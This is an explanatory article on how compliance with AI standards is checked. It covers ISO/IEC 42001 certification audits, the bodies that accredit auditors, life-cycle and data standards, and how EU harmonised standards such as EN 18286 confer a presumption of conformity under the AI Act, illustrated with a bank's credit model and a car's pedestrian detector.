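# Safety Standards for AI Development: How Compliance Is Checked at Each Production Step

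## What standards require and who checks them

A technical standard is a published document in which experts agree how to make, test, describe or manage something. Standards specify the thread of a screw and the size of a shipping container, for example. Committees now also write them for artificial intelligence, covering matters such as how a company records its training data and what tests it runs before releasing a model. Checking whether a company follows a standard is a separate task, and the methods vary widely. The company may sign a statement about its own work, a customer may inspect a supplier, or an outside auditor may spend some days with the company's files and staff.

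Compliance is harder to check for a machine-learning system than for a simple product such as a screw. The system learns its behaviour from examples, so an auditor cannot read the code and compare it line by line with the requirement. A bank, for example, might train a credit-scoring model on its past loans to estimate the chance that a new applicant will fail to repay, then use the estimate to decide whether to lend. A carmaker might train a pedestrian detector, a neural network that marks the people in each camera image so that other software can brake for them. If the detector misses someone, that person may die within seconds. The credit model's errors are harder to notice, because it can overestimate the risk of lending to one group of applicants for years without any single refusal looking wrong.

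### Who writes standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic technology, issue most of the general AI standards. Their members are national standards bodies, which send experts to technical committees. Their joint committee on AI is called SC 42. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards office, reports that SC 42 had published 44 standards as of July 2026 and had 48 more in preparation.

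Europe has its own standards bodies, CEN and, for electrical technology, CENELEC. In June 2021 they set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, which by July 2026 had published 18 documents and was working on another 35. JTC 21 can adopt an ISO/IEC text unchanged, and it writes a new one where EU law requires something different. Each national member of CEN and CENELEC must then issue the European standard as a national one and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it, but companies can still choose not to follow the standard.

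Industry associations also write standards. SAE International, an association of vehicle and aircraft engineers, and EUROCAE, a European association for aviation equipment, created a joint committee on AI in aviation in 2019. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee had published two documents by August 2025, a statement of concerns and a taxonomy. It was still preparing its main guideline, on aircraft equipment that contains machine learning.

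### How a voluntary document becomes binding

None of these bodies can force a company to follow a standard. A standard becomes binding when a contract or a law requires it. DKE's *Conformity Assessment* (2024), an article from the German body for electrotechnical standards, gives an example of such a contract. An American company orders a product from a German manufacturer and requires in the contract that the product first go through an international IEC testing scheme. The manufacturer must then arrange the tests and obtain the certificate. A carmaker can put the same kind of clause into its contract with the supplier of its pedestrian detector.

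EU law often works less directly. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a harmonised standard, a European standard written to support a particular law. If the Commission approves the result and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it gain a presumption of conformity, which means they are presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission, public authorities then bear the burden of disproving conformity. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that it meets the requirements. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286, a quality management standard and the first standard to support the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

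### Organisation, process and product

Requirements in AI work usually apply to an organisation, a process or a product. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, sets requirements for how an organisation sets its AI policy, assigns duties and corrects its mistakes. A process requirement might be that somebody checks every training set for duplicate records, while a product requirement might limit the error rate of the finished model.

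A company can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Suppose the bank has a sound management system, with clear duties and regular internal reviews, but a team short of time skips the duplicate check on the loan records. The bank has then failed the process requirement. It can still meet the requirements on the organisation, because a management system includes the means to find and correct such lapses. The model may also pass its accuracy test, if the duplicates happened to do no harm.

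Another team at the bank carries out every step and files every record. But the bank has lent to few self-employed people, and the model's estimates for them are poor. If the product requirement sets a maximum error for each group of applicants, the model fails it even though the team followed the process. A small lender may have an accurate model, built by one careful statistician, but no management system. So the first thing to check on a certificate is whether it covers the process or the product.

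### Who does the checking

All such checking is called conformity assessment, which means demonstrating that stated requirements are met. It can involve testing (measuring something by a set procedure), inspection, or an audit, in which someone gathers evidence and judges how far the requirements are met. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), a vocabulary standard, sorts these activities by who performs them.

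- First-party assessment is the maker's own. If the bank tests its credit model and signs a declaration, that is first-party work, and it stays so if the bank hires a consultant to do it under the bank's control.
- Second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the product. The carmaker that audits its detector supplier is an example. ISO/IEC also puts consumer groups here, and regulators who enforce product law on users' behalf.
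- Third-party assessment comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest either. If the outcome is favourable, the body issues a certificate.

DKE ranks the maker's own assessment as providing the lowest level of safety and an independent assessment the highest. The ranking is sound with respect to motive, because an outsider has less to gain from a pass. But the bank's own staff can know the model better, since they can rerun every test on every version, whereas a visiting auditor usually works from a sample of records. According to a note in ISO/IEC 17000, a statement of conformity, such as a certificate, does not by itself give any contractual or legal guarantee.

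Other organisations check the independent checkers. ISO's *Conformity assessment* states that ISO does not certify organisations itself. A certification body audits the bank and decides whether to issue the certificate, and an accreditation body assesses whether the certification body is competent and impartial. In Britain, for example, UKAS accredits the certification body BSI.

At the top of the chain, accreditation bodies evaluate one another against their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and agree to recognise each other's work so that a certificate issued in one country is accepted in another. Two international associations ran these agreements until 1 January 2026, when a single body registered in New Zealand replaced them, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026). Existing accreditations carried over.

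Since July 2025, certification bodies that audit AI management systems have had their own standard, ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), or ISO/IEC 42006. It supplements the general rules for certifiers of management systems. To keep auditors from checking their own work, it bars a certification body from selling its ISO/IEC 42001 clients advice on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and from carrying out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection".

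The rules give reason to trust the auditor, but how far they justify trust in the credit model depends on what the auditor examined. Each body attests to the competence of the one below it, and an audit of the bank's management system need not measure how often the model is wrong. Certifying the model itself would be a separate process under ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for product certifiers, although ISO/IEC 42006 allows the product certifier to use the management system certificate as part of the evidence.

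### Verification and validation

People often confuse verification with validation. Verification is checking that a product or a step meets its specified requirements, while validation is checking that the product meets the needs of its intended use.

Suppose the carmaker's specification calls for the detector to find 99% of adults within 50 metres, in daylight, on a fixed set of test images. The detector finds 99.3%, so it passes verification. Then the car enters a street where children step out between parked vans at dusk. The specification didn't cover children or dusk, so verification could not have exposed the gap. Validation might have, if the engineers had tried the detector in the conditions that drivers meet.

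Different fields use "verification" and "validation" differently. In ISO/IEC 17000, the words also apply to claims. One verifies a claim about something that has already happened and validates a claim about a future use. Machine-learning engineers use "validation data" to mean the data on which they compare candidate models and pick one. ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), records this usage and keeps the term "test data" for the separate examples on which the team assesses the final model. If the bank's data scientists report a good "validation score", they have probably used that score to choose the model, which tends to make it overstate the model's performance. An auditor would be wrong to take the score as proof that the model suits the bank's lending.

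### The production pipeline, step by step

The steps that produce an AI system form its production pipeline. *AI system life cycle processes* (ISO/IEC 5338, 2023) describes this pipeline more fully than any other standard. It builds on two older standards for ordinary systems and software, and its 33 processes run from contracts with suppliers to the disposal of the system. Some processes are unchanged from the older standards, others have added notes about AI, and a few are new, such as data preparation. A company may repeat steps, overlap them, or leave some to other firms.

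The older software processes needed additions because a trained model differs from ordinary code in several ways. Its behaviour comes from data. Its decisions are probabilistic, so some will be wrong even when everything works as designed. And its performance can decay after release while nobody touches it, because the world that supplied the data moves on. For machine learning the main steps are these:

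1. Requirements. The team writes down what the model must do and how well. The bank decides which facts about an applicant the model may use and how much error it will tolerate. In AI projects these decisions often change after the first prototype, and again once the system meets situations that nobody foresaw.
2. Data. The team acquires examples, labels them and prepares them for training. A label is the answer attached to an example: "repaid" or "defaulted" for a loan, a box around each person in a street scene. ISO/IEC 22989 calls this answer the ground truth, with a note that it need not match reality. Teams that buy data face a further problem, since it is very hard to write down in a contract what makes a dataset acceptable.
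3. Training. A learning algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit the labels well. Engineers usually try many variants, and ISO/IEC 5338 includes advice to document these experiments.
4. Testing. The team runs the final model on test data kept apart from the training data. ISO/IEC 5338 places this step under verification, and its drafters concede that formal testing of a model's correctness has inherent limits as a guarantee.
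5. Release. The team installs the model where it will work, in the bank's loan software or the car's computer.
6. Operation with updates. The team goes on testing the model in use, under the name continuous validation. It watches for data drift, where the inputs change (electric scooters appear on the roads), and for concept drift, where the right answer for the same input changes (in a recession, an income that used to be safe no longer is). Either may call for retraining, which sends the team back to the data.

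ISO/IEC 22989 has a similar sequence of stages, from inception to retirement. In one of its example life cycles, continuous validation appears only for systems that keep learning during use. ISO/IEC 5338 applies it to all systems. This is safer because the bank's model can become outdated once it has stopped learning.

To conform to ISO/IEC 5338, a company must carry out every process or justify in writing why one is not relevant. But in processes such as staffing, quality management and project planning, only the text of the older software standards is compulsory. The AI-specific points are things a company "should consider", so it could ignore all the AI advice for those processes and still conform.

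### Which documents allow certification

Standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for guidance. An auditor can find that a company has failed to meet a requirement, but a certification body cannot certify a company against a document that contains only guidance or definitions. A technical specification (TS), which a committee publishes before it is ready to issue a full standard, may contain requirements or guidance.

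Drafts are a third case, marked "prEN" for a draft European standard and "DTS" for a draft technical specification. A European draft normally goes through an enquiry, in which national bodies comment and vote, and then a second, formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft AI standard can skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. Comments from the enquiry then wait for the next version, so a company that builds its procedures on the first edition should expect changes.

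Certification needs both requirements and a scheme, which is the set of rules that fix what the certifier examines, against which requirements, and by what method. For AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42006 sets the rules for certifiers. For AI systems themselves, SC 42 was still preparing its guidance on designing schemes, ISO/IEC 42007, in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's list. In the table, "Needs a scheme" means that the document could serve as a basis for certification if some body wrote the rules. The effective date for EN 18286 comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

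| Production step | Document | Kind | Status (July 2026 unless dated) | Certification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | ISO/IEC 42001, AI management systems | Requirements | Published 2023 | Yes, for organisations |
| All steps | EN 18286, quality management for the AI Act | Requirements | Published July 2026; in force as a harmonised standard from October 2026 | Possible for organisations; the AI Act settles when an outside check is compulsory |
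| All steps | ISO/IEC 5338, life cycle processes | Requirements, with AI guidance | Published 2023 | Needs a scheme; companies can declare conformance |
| All steps | ISO/IEC 22989, vocabulary | Definitions | Published 2022 | No |
| All steps, in cars | ISO 26262, functional safety; ISO/PAS 8800, AI in road vehicles | Requirements and guidance | Published | For ISO 26262, yes, under certifiers' own schemes |
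| All steps, in aircraft | ARP6983 / ED-324, machine learning in aircraft equipment | Draft | In preparation in August 2025, with publication then planned for June 2026 | Not as a draft |
| Requirements | prEN 18228, AI risk management | Draft | In enquiry, May 2026 | Not yet |
| Data | ISO/IEC 5259 series, data quality | Requirements and guidance | Published | Needs a scheme |
| Data | ISO/IEC 8183, data life cycle | Guidance | Published 2023 | No |
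| Data | prEN 18284, dataset quality; prEN 18283, bias | Drafts | In preparation | Not yet |
| Training | ISO/IEC 23053, framework for machine learning | Guidance | Published 2022 | No |
| Training | ISO/IEC TS 12791, treatment of unwanted bias | Technical specification | Published 2024 | Needs a scheme |
| Testing | ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, overview of AI testing | Technical specification | Published 2025 | Needs a scheme |
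| Testing | ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3, verification and validation analysis | Draft guidance | Final-draft stage, February 2026 | No |
| Testing | ISO/IEC 24029 series, robustness of neural networks | Requirements and guidance | Published | Needs a scheme |
| Testing | prEN 18281, evaluation of computer vision | Draft | In preparation | Not yet |
| Release | ISO/IEC 12792, transparency taxonomy | Definitions | Published 2025 | No |
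| Release | prEN 18229-2, transparency; prEN 18285, conformity assessment | Drafts | In preparation | Not yet |
| Operation with updates | prEN 18229-1, logging | Draft | Submitted to enquiry, May 2026 | Not yet |
| Operation with updates | ISO/IEC 24970, logging; prEN 18229-3, human oversight; prEN 18282, cybersecurity | Drafts | In preparation | Not yet |

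## Auditing the organisation: ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, their standard for AI management systems, in December 2023, and certification bodies already audit organisations against it. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply it, including a bank that builds its own credit model or a law firm that only uses a chatbot. Manimbo and Sigman (2026), auditors at the American certification body Schellman, report in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* that the organisations adopting the standard include law firms, advertising agencies, medical device firms and developers of frontier models.

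### What the clauses require

Clauses 4 to 10 hold the requirements. ISO uses the same clause numbers and much of the same wording in its standards for quality and information security, so a company that runs one of those systems can extend it to AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), which adopts the international text unchanged, sets out these duties:

- Clause 4, context. The organisation works out its role (it may develop AI, provide it, use it, or all of these) and whose expectations it has to meet. It puts in writing which activities the management system covers.
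- Clause 5, leadership. Top management issues an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
- Clause 6, planning. The organisation assesses risks and impacts, chooses controls and sets objectives, which should be measurable where practicable.
- Clause 7, support. Staff must be competent for their work, and the organisation keeps evidence of this. It also controls its documents, for example by tracking versions.
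- Clause 8, operation. The organisation carries out its plans. It repeats the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes come up.
- Clause 9, evaluation. It decides what to measure and when, audits itself, and has top management review the results.
- Clause 10, improvement. When someone finds a nonconformity, the organisation corrects it, looks for the cause, checks whether the same fault exists elsewhere, and later reviews whether the remedy worked.

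Most of what is specific to AI comes in clause 6. For the risk assessment, the organisation first sets criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then identifies risks, estimates their consequences for itself, for individuals and for society, judges their likelihood where it can, and ranks them. The impact assessment must cover what the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to the people it affects. The bank's risk assessment may focus mainly on bad loans, but its impact assessment should cover the applicant who can't get to work after being wrongly refused a car loan. The bank must take the impact assessment's results into account in its risk assessment, so Schellman's auditors expect the impact assessment to come first.

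The organisation then decides how to treat each risk and which controls it needs. A control is any measure that keeps a risk at its present level or changes it, such as a check, a rule or a software setting. Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups, including policies, data and suppliers. One control requires a process for staff to report concerns, and another requires event logs, at least while the system is in use. Many controls require the organisation to define and document something but let it decide the content.

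An organisation may leave out some of the Annex A controls and design others of its own, but it has to compare its choice with the annex and write a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and gives its reasons for including or excluding controls. It may exclude a control if, for example, the risk assessment showed no need for it. Designated managers then approve the treatment plan and accept whatever risk remains. Annex B gives guidance on carrying out each control, but the organisation need not explain why it followed or ignored that guidance.

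### From application to renewal

If the bank applies for certification, two standards govern the process. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for certifiers of management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for AI. NABCB, India's accreditation body, uses a checklist called the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, which reproduces the rules of both standards, largely clause by clause.

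The bank states in its application the scope it wants, its sites, the processes it outsources, and whether a consultant helped it build the system. Scopes can be narrow. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says it obtained a certificate in November 2024 that covered four named services. The certifier must make sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. If the system shares something, such as a database, with parts of the bank outside the scope, the bank's risk assessment must cover that too.

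Before the audit, the certifier also asks whether the bank will withhold confidential material, such as source code or raw data, and decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without it. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the bank grants access. Otherwise, the bank may be certified without any outsider having seen the model's code or the bank's loan records.

In Stage 1, the auditors review the design of the management system. They read the policy, the risk assessment, the statement of applicability and the other required documents, and judge whether the bank is ready. Their report lists any concerns that could become nonconformities, and the certifier uses it to plan the rest of the audit. At Schellman, this stage typically takes one or two days (Sigman, 2025, *ISO 42001*).

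In stage 2 the auditors check whether the bank follows its own documents. They interview staff, watch people work and read records, typically over one to three weeks. They can't read everything, so they take samples. They must tell the bank, both at the closing meeting and in the report, that sampling makes their conclusions uncertain.

An auditor who finds a nonconformity must cite the specific requirement and the evidence, but must not suggest a cause or a remedy. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and otherwise minor. The certifier can't issue the certificate until it has verified that the bank has corrected every major nonconformity. For a minor one, it only has to accept the bank's plan for correcting it. If the certifier can't verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of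 stage 2, it must repeat stage 2.

Someone who took no part in the audit makes the final decision on certification. The certificate normally runs for three years. It states its scope and the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, and it must include a notice that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. For example, the bank may mention the certificate in its annual report, but it may not put the certifier's mark on its loan app as if the credit model had passed a test.

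The auditors return at least once each calendar year, the first time within twelve months of the certification decision. These surveillance audits are shorter and cover internal audits, management reviews, complaints, changes and previous nonconformities. According to Sigman, auditors retest only a sample of the Annex A controls. AWS completed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. Between visits, the bank must report changes that could affect its management system. The standard's examples include new owners and reorganisations, but not a newly trained version of the credit model.

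In the third year, before the certificate expires, the auditors assess the whole system again. The certifier can also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint. It must suspend the certificate if the bank seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or refuses the yearly audits.

### One data check at the bank

Under control A.7.4 of Annex A, the organisation documents its requirements for data quality and makes sure that its data meet them. Suppose the bank has identified faulty loan records as a cause of wrong refusals in its risk assessment. It therefore lists A.7.4 as necessary in its statement of applicability. Its AI policy commits it to training lending models only on data that have passed documented checks.

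A written procedure puts this into practice. The bank retrains the model every month, and before each run a data steward counts duplicate loans and missing incomes. At most 0.1% of the records may be duplicates, and at most 2% may lack an income. If the data fail, the bank doesn't train on them until the steward repairs them or the head of credit risk signs an exception. The steward files a record of each check. The record dated 3 March 2026 lists the dataset's version number, its size (412,000 loans), 0.04% duplicates, 1.3% missing incomes, the result "pass" and the steward's name.

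At stage 1 the auditor reads the policy, the statement of applicability and the procedure, and checks that they agree. At stage 2 the auditor asks for a list of the past year's twelve training runs and picks four. For each run, the version number in the steward's record should match the one in the training log, and the check should have come before training. The steward then explains what happens when data fail the check, and repeats one check while the auditor watches.

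| What the auditor finds | Likely result |
|---|---|
| All four records are complete, and each check came before the training | Conformity |
| One check took place two days after the training | Minor nonconformity, because the bank broke its own procedure once |
| One dataset had 3.1% missing incomes, and nobody signed an exception | Minor if it happened once; major if the auditor doubts that a failed check ever stops the training |
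| No records exist after January, when the steward left | Major nonconformity, because the control has stopped working |
| The bank excluded A.7.4 on the ground that its data team is experienced | Nonconformity in risk treatment, unless the risk assessment supports the exclusion |
| The records are in order, but the data contain few self-employed borrowers | Possibly none, if the bank never set a requirement about this |

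Auditors might disagree on how to grade some of these cases. If the records stop in January, the bank has to appoint someone to resume the checks. It also has to find out why nobody took over the steward's task and whether other models have the same gap.

The case of the self-employed borrowers is harder. The guidance in Annex B mentions how well training data represent the people the model will be used on, and it tells organisations to consider bias. But an auditor who checks the data only against the bank's own requirements will find that the data comply. A more alert auditor could ask why the impact assessment left out the self-employed, so whether the audit exposes the problem depends a good deal on who carries it out.

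Whether the auditor finds a faulty record also depends on which records they pick. If three of the twelve records are faulty and the auditor chooses four at random, the chance that all four are sound is (9 × 8 × 7 × 6) / (12 × 11 × 10 × 9), or about 25%. If only one record is faulty, the auditor will miss it two times in three. ISO/IEC 42006 provides for choosing evidence by risk, so a good auditor should do better than random selection, for instance by picking the month the steward left.

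### Who may audit, and for how long

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets minimum qualifications for auditors of AI management systems, because these audits take knowledge that an auditor of, say, factory quality may not have. Each auditor must have at least four years of full-time work experience in IT or data protection and at least one year of work connected with AI. The auditor must also have completed 24 hours of relevant training and, within the last five years, gained experience in three management system audits or ten audit days. Together, the audit team must know all the Annex A controls and the client's technical field, such as fraud detection or computer vision. The certifier may not outsource the audit.

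One year of AI work should be enough to check that the bank validated its model, but it is little preparation for judging whether the bank chose a sound validation method. Experienced auditors were also scarce when the standard appeared. A team leader should have taken part in audits under someone who has done at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but until the end of 2027 three information security audits may count instead.

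A compulsory annex governs how long the audit must last. Certifiers calculate the length from the number of people who work with AI. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* estimates five auditor days for a team of one to ten people who develop AI systems. Headcount is a rough guide, since five people can look after one model or fifty.

The ban on selling advice to certification clients, and on doing their internal audits, applies even to small favours. An auditor may point out that the bank could improve its data checks, but may not recommend a particular tool. A certifier may teach a public course with generic content, but not an in-house course for the bank. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also bars people who have advised the bank from taking part in its audits, and recognises a gap of two years as a safeguard. These rules leave another conflict of interest, because the bank chooses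 the certifier and pays its fees. ISO/IEC 17021-1 therefore requires certifiers to examine their sources of income and show that commercial pressure does not compromise their impartiality.

A firm can also issue certificates without accreditation. Sigman recalls that one organisation claimed to hold the first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before the standard's final draft had come out. To accredit a certifier, an outside body reviews its procedures and watches it carry out an audit. Certifiers must now also comply with ISO/IEC 42006 to offer accredited certification, according to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006*.

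At least four certifiers are accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman describes itself as the first to obtain this accreditation from ANAB, an American accreditation body, which has also accredited DQS. BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) reports that BSI was the first to obtain it from UKAS in Britain, and UKAS has also accredited LRQA. There is no comparable figure for the number of certificates issued. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), which summarises the latest results of ISO's yearly survey of certificates, covers 16 standards but not ISO/IEC 42001.

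### What the certificate leaves open

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum for how well a model must perform. Annex B uses the F1 score to illustrate how an organisation might set its own. For the bank, this score would combine precision (P), the share of applicants flagged as future defaulters who do default, with recall (R), the share of actual defaulters whom the model flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.3 has an F1 score of about 0.38. If the bank has set its target at 0.35, the model meets it. A rival whose model scores 0.55 against a target of 0.6 has a shortfall to address, even though its model scores higher. The guidance tells organisations to consider expert advice, the expectations of the people concerned and how well the work went without AI. An auditor could object to a very low target if it contradicted the bank's own risk criteria. However,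 the standard sets no minimum score, so an auditor cannot fail the bank for missing one.

The choice of scope matters at least as much. The bank could seek certification only for its customer-service chatbot and leave out the credit model. The certificate would be accurate, but a loan applicant who saw only the bank's announcement might think it covered the credit model too. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids the bank to imply that the certificate covers activities outside the scope, but a careful reader should still ask for the scope and the statement of applicability, which lists the bank's controls. The bank has to make that statement available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so it has some room to refuse.

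The audit also does not determine whether the bank obeys the law. A note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that a certification audit is not a legal compliance audit. European companies have a separate quality management standard for the AI Act, EN 18286.

### Conformity and technical assurance

*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) proposes a method for assessing conformity and assurance separately when AI controls a physical machine. It divides clauses 4 to 10 into 159 audit questions. For each question, an assessor codes the evidence, and fixed rules turn the codes into an audit verdict, such as conformity or a minor or major nonconformity. Without changing that verdict, the assessor then scores the practice behind it from 0 to 4 on each of five points: how traceable it is, how consistently people apply it, how well they monitor it, whether they improve it, and how well it connects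 with other parts of the system. The assessor also records where the practice belongs, such as in governance, sensing or human supervision. Further rules set a target according to the danger and recommend a next step, which may be a technical test.

To try this out, they invented Meridian Robotics, a company that operates mobile robots, and wrote its records. Meridian conformed on 143 of the 159 questions (89.9%). They then averaged the scores for monitoring, improvement and connection, and counted an average of 2.5 or more as high assurance. Only 49 of the 143 conforming answers (34.3%) reached that level. With four other ways of setting the cutoff, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%.

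These percentages describe an invented company, so they cannot show how common the gap is among real ones. Surve and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they have not tested whether different assessors would agree. The second judgement, like the first, rests on documents, so a high rating would not mean that anyone had tested a robot. Meridian also had seven major nonconformities, which it would have had to correct before obtaining a certificate. The example still shows how a practice can satisfy a clause although nobody monitors it closely. Notably, Meridian left the network that carries the robots' stop commands outside the scope of its management system.

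Surve and colleagues also applied the method to a real accident. In San Francisco in October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi stopped, but then pulled over as programmed while the pedestrian was still underneath. Using public records, Surve and colleagues could answer 51 of the 159 questions, and 50 of those answers were nonconformities. They left the other 108 open for lack of evidence.

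The results show why a list of nonconformities is not enough to guide repairs. One major finding concerned how Cruise communicated about the accident, and another concerned the software's decision to move after the collision. A company can improve its disclosure through rules and reviews, but to correct the software, engineers have to test the control logic and make sure the car stays still. Other findings were that the car failed to keep track of the pedestrian's position and that remote staff could not step in before the manoeuvre ended.

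The exercise does not show that an audit would have prevented the accident. ISO/IEC 42001 did not yet exist in October 2023, and Surve and colleagues worked with hindsight, from investigations that concentrated on what went wrong. An auditor visiting before the crash might have found that Cruise had no adequate process for thinking through rare collisions. But somebody would probably have had to run this situation in a simulator or on a test track to discover that the car would drive off with a person beneath it, and a management system audit doesn't include such tests.

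Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can answer that it was never meant to do this. One management system may govern many AI systems, and no single accuracy threshold would suit a credit model, a chatbot and a pedestrian detector. Test results also go out of date quickly. If the bank retrains its model every month, a customer can learn little about the April version from a test certificate for the March one, but the duty to check the data and reassess significant changes applies to both. Manimbo and Sigman describe the standard as a "governance backbone", to which a company can add more technical schemes. Their argument is reasonable, although Schellman sells these audits and its staff therefore have an interest in making it.

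The reply explains why the standard has no performance threshold, but the certificate is still not evidence that a particular model is accurate or safe, which is usually what matters to a loan applicant or a carmaker's customer. The reply also depends on the assumption that certified organisations keep their controls running between the yearly visits, and the standard's requirements alone cannot show whether they do.

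## The European AI Act: when following a standard counts as following the law

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has no special standing under the EU's AI Act. A company that wants the law's presumption of conformity has to follow a harmonised standard, and the standards now in preparation concern what the Act calls high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use. Annex III lists these uses, which include hiring, border control and assessing people's creditworthiness, so it covers the bank's credit model. Others are high-risk because they keep a product safe, if the product falls under one of the laws in Annex I (on toys or lifts, for example) and needs an outside assessment.

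Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. Article 15, for instance, requires a system to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy", but the Act gives no figure. EU product law has worked this way since 1985, with legislators writing the essential requirements and leaving the technical details to standards.

### From request to citation

The procedure begins with a request from the European Commission, which sent CEN and CENELEC its first request on AI in 2023, before the Act became law, and a revised one in June 2025. In February 2026, the Commission explained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the two bodies must report on their progress every six months and describe how they have involved small companies and civil society.

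The joint committee JTC 21 then writes a draft. National standards bodies appoint its experts. Seven Commission officials follow the work as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts but do not write the text or vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts and found problems with the standards' level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

The next stage is a public enquiry. The draft of EN 18286, the quality management standard, entered it on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* (2026), a catalogue entry from a company that sells standards. Anyone can comment on a draft through a national standards body. Some organisations can also comment directly, including 17 in JTC 21, according to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post. The approval stage for EN 18286 opened and closed on the same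 day, 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). This suggests that the members skipped the formal vote that normally follows an enquiry. CEN and CENELEC published the standard in July.

Publishing a standard has no legal effect by itself. The Commission first reviews the standard against the law and its own request, using a checklist it has agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The text should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. A quality management standard fits this last criterion badly because it is mostly about the company.

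The Commission nevertheless accepted EN 18286 and cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation five days later. The Commission can restrict a citation, for example by excluding a clause from the presumption, so a provider has to read the decision together with the standard.

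### What the presumption covers

If a system conforms to a cited standard, authorities must presume that it meets the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 "covered by those standards or parts thereof", as the European Commission put it in its 2025 request. The presumption extends only to what the standard covers, so if the bank follows a standard on cybersecurity, it gains no presumption about the quality of its loan data. These standards also give it no presumption under other laws, such as those on data protection or consumer credit.

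EN 18286 supports Article 17, which raises the legal question of whether a standard can give a presumption of conformity with that article. Article 17 sets a duty for the provider, not a requirement for the system, and is outside the range of articles in the request's summary. The Commission evidently believes a standard can give this presumption, since it once examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could. A supervisor is unlikely to contest that view, but a court could still have to rule on it.

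An authority, normally the national financial supervisor in the bank's case, can rebut the presumption. It can demand the technical documentation and the training data, and under stricter conditions the source code. It might find that the credit model predicts twice as many defaults among self-employed applicants as actually occur. The bank may have departed from the standard without noticing, in which case it never had the presumption. If the bank did follow the standard, the standard itself may be inadequate, and the Act expressly allows for that possibility when an authority acts against a system. Under Article 82, the authority can also order changes to a system that complies with the Act if the system still puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.

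A member state or the European Parliament can also object to the standard as a whole. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. Withdrawal would end the presumption for every company that relies on the standard, including those whose systems have caused no problems.

### What EN 18286 adds to ISO/IEC 42001

Under Article 17, every provider of a high-risk system must have a quality management system that includes thirteen listed elements. The provider must write down its strategy for complying with the Act, including how it will manage later changes to the model. It needs procedures for design, quality control and testing, and must state how often it will run the tests. Its data procedures must cover collection, labelling, storage and everything else it does with data before release. It must also name the technical standards it applies and explain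 how it will meet any requirement they don't cover.

After release, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents to the authorities. The remaining items include risk management, record-keeping, resources, contact with authorities and customers, and a framework setting out the responsibilities of managers and staff.

EN 18286 gives providers detailed requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining such a system. CEN-CENELEC describe it as a framework for governance, life cycle control and documentation that applies in every sector. Much of this resembles ISO/IEC 42001, and a company certified to that standard can probably reuse its version control, internal audits and staff training. But Article 17 requires a provider to include data management, while ISO/IEC 42001 can allow the bank to exclude the standard's control on data quality.

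The European Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could serve for Article 17 and ruled it out because the standard has a different concept of risk and a different overall objective. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad, so an unexpected profit on car loans counts as a risk. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation pursue its own aims for AI responsibly, while Article 17 is meant to ensure that the provider complies with the Act. The two systems overlap, since ISO/IEC 42001 does require the bank to assess harm to applicants, but a company could run the ISO system well and still neglect a legal duty.

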